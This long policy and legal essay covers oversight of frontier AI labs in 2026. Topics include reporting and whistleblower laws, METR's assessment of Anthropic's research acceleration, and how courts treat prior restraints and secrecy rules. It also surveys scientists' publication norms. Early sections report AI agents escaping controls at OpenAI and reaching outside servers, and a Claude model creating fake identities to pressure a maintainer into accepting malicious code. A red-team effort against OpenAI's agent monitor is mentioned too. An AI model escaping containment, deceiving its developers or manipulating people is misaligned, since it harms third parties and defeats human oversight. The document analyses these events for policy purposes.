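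In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) argue for much greater alarm. According to their chronology, agents began escaping controls within OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet, but OpenAI gave no public account until the end of July. In August METR published an investigation that, in their view, showed that events were much worse than the first announcements had implied. Hugging Face published its own account of the intrusion. If the dates are right, outsiders did not learn of the company's containment problem for about two months.

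In a July exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both published accounts, and that the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute knew about the incident because it was running the experiment. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached outside systems in the companies' own tests.

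California's law was already in force, but it probably required few, if any, reports on these incidents. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. To count as a catastrophe, property damage must exceed $1 billion in a single incident and meet the law's other conditions.

The rule on deception comes closest to covering what OpenAI's agents did. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The rule exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but a test of hacking ability is not obviously one of them. OpenAI could argue that the risk had not materially increased, or that the models were below the compute threshold. Any report would be confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule worked.

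The duties in New York and Illinois had not yet begun. European officials would have had to show that the Act covered models being tested, including one that was unreleased, and that the harm was serious enough.

Much of the later investigation was therefore voluntary. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident in September, according to METR's *Updates*. In October METR reported that one of its staff and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses in the version OpenAI was using up to July 21. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but that METR had not verified the repairs.

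It would be hard to prosecute a company for such an escape. The main US computer crime law punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission. Prosecutors would have to show that somebody at the company intended the intrusion, and a failed test usually suggests that nobody did. The UK's Computer Misuse Act has a similar requirement.

The owner of a damaged system would have a better chance with a negligence claim. The owner would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a loss. US courts often limit claims for purely financial losses, but the cost of cleaning up damaged servers may be recoverable. According to Breakthrough Journal, there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. If so, the owner's case is stronger, because the obvious cause of the damage is that staff ran powerful software in a badly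 secured environment.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Unlike an incident, a gradual change in how a laboratory does research may leave no traces outside the company. The best evidence on such change therefore comes from an unusually open arrangement at Anthropic, where METR's staff worked from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny, the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

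*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic also withheld some information it considered too sensitive.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The benchmark evidence alone therefore supports some acceleration more firmly than a doubling.

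METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

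Readers cannot check how METR reached its overall conclusion. Under the terms in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It told readers they would have to trust its judgement far more than was ideal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that Anthropic received about 100 pages for review and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

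METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

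The public wording was defensible if read literally, but it understated how close Anthropic was to doubling its speed. This mattered because the company's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A California official who received a similar summary could not have noticed the understatement, because METR found it by reading the longer document.

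METR had found a different problem in Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Companies can also be wrong about their own safeguards, and no reporting rule can make them disclose faults they have not found. Anthropic's August report disclosed a gap in a safety filter that had lasted eleven months and that the company had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

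The arrangement at Anthropic was still far from a government inspection. Halfway through, the company dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety research and capabilities work. Anthropic's own published data, described in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, put the safety share at about 6% in one week of July, but METR did not verify the split. The company may have had good reasons for dropping the check, but a regulator would want an outsider to confirm a number like this.

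METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts these arrangements with the stricter independence required of bank examiners. In the United States, for example, senior examiners generally must wait a year after leaving their agency before taking a job with a bank they supervised.

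METR's record suggests it can still be critical. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but had made no redactions. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all let METR examine their most capable internal models, but any of them could have refused.

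### What employees can reveal

Employees often know about an experiment long before an auditor or official does. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. It also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

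Outsiders can confirm part of this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, taken from METR's assessment. The claims about control are much harder to check. California requires no transparency report before a model is released, so until then the public has to rely on voluntary disclosures and leaks.

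SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer outside the safety teams would usually have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

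New York's general law already protects employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety. Since August 2026, whistleblower protection in the European Union has covered breaches of the AI Act. Employees there can also contact the AI Office directly through a secure channel.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how limited these protections can be. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how the researchers had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's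 communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

The public record does not show who is right. A company must be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, and cooperating with an outside evaluator does not give staff permission to share everything. But METR is a private nonprofit, so SB 53 does not protect employees who disclose information to it. An employee could lose their job for telling METR about a real danger, while a colleague fired for telling the attorney general the same thing would have a legal claim. If governments want to rely on private evaluators, they should probably protect people who give those evaluators information under agreed rules.

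### Secrecy, security and speech

In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report. He accepted that they made the work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap". Competitors could then speed up too, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument against publication, though also a convenient one for a company that wants to protect its lead. It is much weaker as an argument against showing the evidence to a regulator in confidence, because METR's staff had already seen it.

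Confidential files still have to be kept safe. A state agency that held training methods from every frontier developer would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. Evaluators are targets too. In August METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its public systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive. California's short summaries would do little damage if they leaked, but they contain too little detail to test a company's claims. A better compromise may be for officials to read sensitive data on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions.

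Companies can also object that a reporting duty forces them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. The Supreme Court has given governments more freedom to require purely factual disclosures in advertising since a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. A duty to report confidentially that a model entered another company's servers should be fairly easy to defend, but a duty to publish an opinion on whether a model could cause a catastrophe is more open to challenge.

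A factual rule would also produce more useful reports. If a summary only describes risk as "low", an official can't use it to compare one company with another. Anthropic has shown that a company can report more exact figures. Business Today reported that by August 2026, Claude could complete most of the task from a general instruction, under human oversight, in 26% of the company's measured AI research work, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company's monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their decisions, or more than 20,000 in a month.

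Developers have no common method for such measurements, so two companies could report different figures for the same practice. Anthropic also chose what to measure and used AI in the work. A regulator could set the definitions and require every developer to report the same measurements. New York's office seems the best placed of the American regulators to try this, because it can make rules.

### Inspectors and trial registers

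The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, so it does not rely on summaries alone. Plants must give these inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, but this offer is voluntary and the company can withdraw it. The commission also moves inspectors to another site after several years so that they do not get too close to the people they supervise. Industry fees pay for most of the commission's budget, but plant owners do not choose the inspectors.

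Inspectors can miss serious problems even with constant access. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Inspectors based at the plant had missed the corrosion for years, and the regulator had let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection. In 2006 the owner agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements about the plant's condition. Inspectors at an AI company would face a similar difficulty, since they would need to know which of many thousands of experiments to examine.

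The US Constitution would allow inspections of AI laboratories, but perhaps not surprise visits without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, although they can get one without suspecting a crime. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it said it had recognised only four, including mining and gun sales. If Congress created a licence for AI laboratories, it could avoid most of the dispute by making access a condition of the licence.

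Medicine offers a lighter model, in which trials are registered in advance so that a company cannot easily pretend later that one never took place. Drug companies used to publish only their favourable trials. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for hiding unfavourable results on an antidepressant for children, and the company settled for $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of its trials. The next year, leading medical journals began refusing to publish a trial unless its organisers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Since 2007, US law has required organisers to register most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest stage, and usually to report the results within a year of finishing.

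Registration works less well when nobody enforces it. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in *The Lancet* in 2020 that organisers had reported results on time for only 41% of the trials covered by the American rule and had reported no results for 36%. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but regulators had not imposed any.

An AI register could record the date when each large training run started and the date when most employees got access to the resulting model. Brinsa considers the access date one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment, because it shows when a model could begin to affect the development of its successor. A company could file both dates without revealing how it trained the model. Medical journals could enforce registration because researchers wanted to publish, but AI companies often prefer to keep their results private. A regulator would therefore need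 another way to find missing entries, such as comparing the register with a data centre's records of large computing jobs.

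## Can a government stop a private result from being published?

US officials can ask private researchers to keep a dangerous finding secret, but courts almost never let the government block publication in advance. Congress has made exceptions for nuclear information and for inventions in patent applications, but it has passed no secrecy law specifically for AI research.

### The test for a prior restraint

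US courts distrust prior restraints, such as court orders that forbid publication, more than punishment after publication. An author prosecuted for an article has already put it before readers and can argue the case to a jury, while a court order keeps the article from being published. The author usually has to obey the order until a court lifts it, even if it turns out to be unconstitutional.

The leading early case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state court had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the order, but accepted that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times and Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Court ruled six to three that the government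 had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that, to justify a restraint, publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Only one other justice joined that opinion, but lawyers and lower courts often treat its wording as the test.

Courts impose specific requirements on licensing rules. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required the board to decide quickly and, if it wanted to ban a film, to go to court itself and prove that the ban was lawful. Courts also expect clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse permission simply because they dislike the speaker.

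### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 The Progressive, an American magazine, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all the information came from unclassified sources. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allows it to seek an injunction against the disclosure of nuclear weapons data.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, District Judge Warren (1979) barred the magazine from printing the technical parts of the article. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would also need heavy industry and skilled scientists. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but that people could repair that damage later, whereas wrongly allowing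 publication might contribute to a nuclear war. He also pointed out that the Pentagon Papers were historical, and that Congress had passed a specific law on nuclear data.

The ruling is hard to reconcile with Stewart's requirement of direct and immediate harm. The government claimed only that publication would make other countries more likely to acquire the weapon, or to acquire it earlier. A foreign government would still have had to read the article, build the factories and decide to use the bomb. In effect, Warren accepted a small chance of enormous harm instead of requiring proof that harm would follow.

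The injunction also failed to keep the secret. Officials had mistakenly declassified a report with detailed weapons information, and a researcher found it on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Scientists at a government laboratory complained in a letter that officials had revealed more by tacitly confirming that Morland's design was largely correct. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, the Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published another letter, by a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby and had worked out his own design.

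The government then dropped the case about six months after the injunction began, and Morland's article appeared in November. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit wrote only one word, "dismissed", so no higher court decided whether Warren was right. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent, but a district court's ruling does not bind other judges.

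### Bernstein's encryption program

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley. In the early 1990s the United States regulated strong encryption as a munition. The State Department told Bernstein that he would need an export licence to publish the program's source code, the version people can read, because foreigners might see it. Bernstein sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

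In 1996 a federal district judge ruled that source code was speech, and later that year she held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The government then moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, but the judge rejected the new rules as well. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one. It found that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not get a court to review a refusal. The panel limited its ruling to source code that cryptographers use to exchange ideas, and expressed no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs.

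The panel's opinion in *Bernstein* is not a precedent even in the Ninth Circuit, though many people still cite it as proof that code is speech. The court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. A judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003, after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

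*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a better authority. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate, but it did not decide whether the licensing rules were valid. A year later the Second Circuit also accepted that code can be speech, but it upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges allowed the order because of what the program did.

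The government abandoned its position in both *Progressive* and *Bernstein* before a final ruling on appeal. This is likely to happen again, because once a secret becomes public or officials relax a rule, judges have little left to decide.

### Secrecy laws that cover private findings

The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The definition applies no matter who did the work, so a private physicist's calculation can be secret as soon as the physicist writes it down, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who discloses restricted data with reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for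 up to ten years.

The government has seldom used this power against private research, but it still can. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company developed. Prosecutions are rare, partly because a trial can force the government to reveal more of the secret. Agencies often discipline an employee who leaks instead, but they cannot do that to a scientist who never worked for them.

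The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers all technologies, but only when someone applies for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, and the office can renew it indefinitely. Inventors who comply can claim compensation. Breaking the order can lead to the loss of patent rights and up to two years in prison.

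The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted only 40. A less formal source, the video *Your patent sucks*, gives the latest total as 6,543 for fiscal 2025.

Few of these orders affect purely private work. The patent office calls an order a "John Doe" order when the government has no property interest in the invention. The Federation of American Scientists counted 39 of these among the 132 new orders in fiscal 2017, and according to the video, there were 18 in fiscal 2025. They can still be a serious burden. In 1978 a group of inventors in Seattle received an order on a voice scrambler they had developed with their own money, and the government withdrew the order only after several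 months and much press coverage.

An AI company can easily avoid such an order by not applying for a patent. It can instead keep a new training method as a trade secret or publish it in a paper. The Act therefore works best on inventors who want a patent and are willing to show officials their invention to get one.

### The policy of open research

Since 1985, US policy has left most science open. President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 that year, after a long argument over how much the Soviet Union was learning from American universities. The directive keeps the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the work. The directive distinguishes fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish, from proprietary research and industrial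 development. Later administrations have reaffirmed the policy, but it is not a statute and a president could withdraw it.

The directive does little for a private AI laboratory, because it concerns federally funded work and excludes research that a company keeps to itself. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information protects the company better, because it lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. A company's own discovery normally falls outside these categories, unless it is restricted data.

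The exemptions for fundamental research and published information in the export rules follow the same approach. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that these exemptions also leave published model weights outside the controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. A company could therefore have needed a licence to send weights to a single foreign customer but not to post them online for everyone. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints.

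### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. NIH had funded both. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

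The board could only make a request. The government had not classified the research, and under Directive 189 it had no other approved way to restrict the results. The journals delayed publication while officials looked for a way to share the missing details with scientists and health agencies that needed them, but nobody found a workable system in time. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and new information from the scientists. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

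Meanwhile the Dutch government used European Union rules on technology with both civilian and military uses to require Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence within days. The rules exempted "basic scientific research", but a Dutch court decided in 2013 that the exemption did not cover this paper. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, because Fouchier's employer already had the licence and had nothing more to gain from the case. The main legal question therefore stayed open, as it did in the American cases.

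A group of scientists anticipated disputes like this in a brief in the *Progressive* case. They told Judge Warren that recombinant DNA research might one day produce findings too dangerous to publish, and suggested settling such conflicts outside court. The American part of the bird flu dispute was settled that way, but NIH was funding the research, and the researchers had reason to stay on good terms with it. A company without grants can refuse a similar request more easily, although some companies withhold results voluntarily.

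### Could the government classify AI research?

Suppose researchers at an American company find a way to train a very capable hacking model with a hundredth of the usual computing power. They used no public money and want to publish the method. The table shows how far the government's existing powers would allow it to stop them.

| Power | Could it stop the paper? |
|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Only if the paper contained restricted nuclear data |
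| Patent secrecy order | Only if the company applied for a patent |
| Ordinary classification | Not while the finding remained the company's own |
| Export controls | Probably not, because they exclude published information |
| Court injunction | Only with strong proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm |

Congress could try to close the gap by making certain AI findings secret from the start, as it did for nuclear data. Mark and Scher argue that enforcing such a law against a publisher would be a classic prior restraint. Classifying research would not in itself be a prior restraint. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the newspapers got them, and the restraint began only when the government went to court. In an AI case, officials would need hard evidence of the danger. They had such evidence for nuclear weapons, but Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not demonstrated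 comparable destruction. They found no clear precedent for stopping a publication because of a speculative risk, even one to human survival.

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make the danger less speculative, but they were far less destructive than a nuclear explosion. The imaginary paper is still a stronger case for secrecy than Morland's article in one respect. A reader would need only chips and some skill to use the paper, whereas using Morland's article would take a national weapons programme, so the harm could follow much sooner.

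Mark and Scher's argument is less convincing about what a secrecy law could achieve without an injunction. A researcher who risks ten years in prison may decide not to publish, and then the government doesn't need to ask a court for a prior restraint. Companies can also accept secrecy by contract. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review, and awarded the government the profits from a book he had published without it. AI staff who sign similar agreements to work with classified information could also need approval for some of their later writing.

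The main weakness in the case for classification is that the law's scope would be hard to define. Nuclear weapons data is a fairly distinct subject, while a more efficient training method could improve a medical model as much as a hacking tool. A narrow definition might miss a slightly different method, and a broad one could make much of computer science secret. Secrecy would also keep the finding from people who defend computer networks.

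### Are model weights speech?

Publishing a model's weights is different from publishing a paper about it. A model with 500 billion weights is mostly a list of 500 billion numbers, which no person could usefully read in full. But anyone with enough computing power can download the list and run the model. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects such a file.

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights mainly give instructions to a machine, while people use source code to express ideas to each other. Mark and Scher similarly compare weights to object code. They add that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*. The panel in fact left that question open.

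This argument would also apply to a digital film, which is unreadable without a machine, yet nobody doubts that the film is speech. Rozenshtein's side could reply that a film file always contains the same message, while weights produce different text for each user. But scientists also share weights so that others can study them, which looks more like ordinary scientific communication.

An opposing essay in Lawfare says that large language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Under that view, most restrictions would face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass. The claim fits a chatbot much better than an agent that breaks into a server, though both can run on the same model weights.

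TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends AI output by appealing to the public's right to information and the right to editorial control. These are good arguments against censoring a chatbot's answers, but they support a developer's right to publish the model's weights less clearly, since users can read the answers without downloading the model.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's answer is hard to treat as one person's message to another, since a chatbot may prefer Paul among the Beatles when neither the user nor anyone at the company does. But it accepts that some AI laws could violate the First Amendment. It treats model weights as tools for expression that get weaker protection than speech itself. This would leave room for safety rules, but courts would have to decide how much weaker the protection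 is, and developers could not be sure in advance which rules would survive.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether the First Amendment protects model weights, but suggests that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections regardless. Legislators could then act before the courts settle the question, and the law would have a better chance of surviving whichever way the courts decide. Judging by the rules from *Freedman*, courts would look for safeguards including a public standard, a short deadline and a duty on the government to justify a refusal in court.

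The unpublished review framework of August 2026 would probably fail these requirements if the government made it compulsory and courts treated weights as speech. It currently appears to exclude open-weight models, both American and Chinese. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) considers this exclusion a mistake. Clear standards might also answer some critics of the current system. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, written for EFF, Noble and McSherry (2026) called the Trump administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst, citing the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic.

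Short deadlines are the hardest part of such a licence. A film censor can watch a film in an afternoon, but testers may need months to find out what a model can do, especially after users retrain it. If the government misses the deadline and the developer publishes the weights, a later refusal is useless. A longer deadline would allow better tests but make a court more likely to see the delay itself as censorship.

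### Prior restraint in Europe

European judges are more willing than American judges to accept a temporary ban on publication. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints with special care but does not presume them unlawful. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), it accepted temporary orders against newspaper reports on a former intelligence officer's memoirs, but only until the book appeared in the United States and the information stopped being secret. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), it ruled against a ban that kept a researcher from repeating claims about the dangers of microwave ovens. The court asks whether a restriction is necessary and proportionate, so a short, narrow ban on a dangerous AI paper would probably have a better chance there than in the United States. Some national constitutions protect publication more strongly. Germany's forbids censorship,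 which lawyers understand as compulsory review before publication. The Dutch constitution allows people to publish in the press without prior permission, yet Fouchier still needed an export licence for a journal article.

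## When do scientists and firms hold back on their own?

Because courts rarely let the US government block a publication, most decisions to keep dangerous findings secret have been voluntary. They often follow a publication norm, a shared expectation among researchers about what to publish and when. Researchers can withhold a whole result, or announce it but keep back the method, the code or a model's weights. They can keep the withheld material from everyone or share it with officials and trusted colleagues. Under some norms, scientists also postpone the experiment itself. These norms have no legal force, so a person who ignores one usually risks only their reputation, unless a journal, employer or funder enforces it.

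| Case | Who decided | What they held back | For how long | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1939–40 | Individual physicists, then a committee working with journals | Papers, from everyone outside trusted groups | Mostly until after the war | None in 1939; from 1940 a journal could hold the paper |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Eleven biologists, then a conference | Certain experiments | About seven months | Colleagues' disapproval |
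| Cryptography, from 1981 | Each author, after advice from the National Security Agency (NSA) | Whatever the NSA asked them to remove | No fixed limit | None |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | The larger models, training code and data | Almost nine months | None |
| Mirror organisms, since 2024 | 38 scientists, then US funding agencies | Creating the organisms | Until strong evidence shows they are safe | Disapproval; since July 2026, possible loss of federal money |

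### Physicists and the chain reaction

In early 1939, soon after German chemists reported splitting the uranium atom, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that the process might release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and therefore a bomb. He asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish measurements of those neutrons. Physicists at Columbia University asked their journal to hold two papers. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris declined to join, partly because related American results were already public. In April the group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. That one group's decision to publish was enough to end the agreement, and the Columbia physicists then published too. The same month, German physicists wrote to their government about possible uses of fission.

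A second attempt, in 1940, worked much better. The physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee, and American journals sent it papers on fission before printing them. Authors did not lose credit, because the journals recorded when each paper arrived and published many of them after the war. It also helped that Germany had occupied Paris by then, and that a few editors could cover most of the American work.

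But readers can learn something when scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, and wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb.

### Asilomar and mirror organisms

Biologists have been more successful at holding back experiments than at withholding findings. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of recombinant DNA work. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They decided that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should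 wait. NIH based its 1976 guidelines largely on their advice.

Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, no company yet sold a product that depended on it, and the pause was short. Critics pointed out that the scientists in charge had an interest in avoiding stricter laws, and that they mostly left deliberate misuse off the agenda.

The warning about mirror organisms came much earlier in the research. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that bacteria built from mirror-image molecules might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had hoped to create such cells. They recommended that nobody create them without strong evidence of safety, but did not object to making single mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as medicines. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages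 so that others could check their reasoning.

The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so they gave up little by holding back. Nineteen months later, the US government included mirror organisms in its July 2026 funding ban, but the scientists' norm is still the main restraint on a laboratory with only private money.

### Sending cryptography papers to the NSA

In the late 1970s the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, became worried about university research on encryption and suggested a compulsory review of papers. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education, a university association, recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send drafts to the NSA, which could ask for changes and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. A five-member committee would advise on disputes, but authors could publish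 anyway. One member of the group dissented, the computer scientist George Davida, whose invention the government had placed under a secrecy order in 1978.

Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, which seldom objected. The arrangement gave the agency early notice of new work with little burden on researchers, but it could not stop someone else from releasing a paper. In 1989, Xerox decided not to publish an encryption paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA raised concerns, but an outside reviewer had already given a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

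### From GPT-2 to withheld papers

OpenAI brought staged release to wide attention in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The company published a paper and the smallest version of the model, but kept back the larger ones because it feared people would use them for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released bigger versions in May and August. Also in August, two former Brown University students released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay gave researchers some time to study how to detect the model's output, but the danger turned out to be small, and critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

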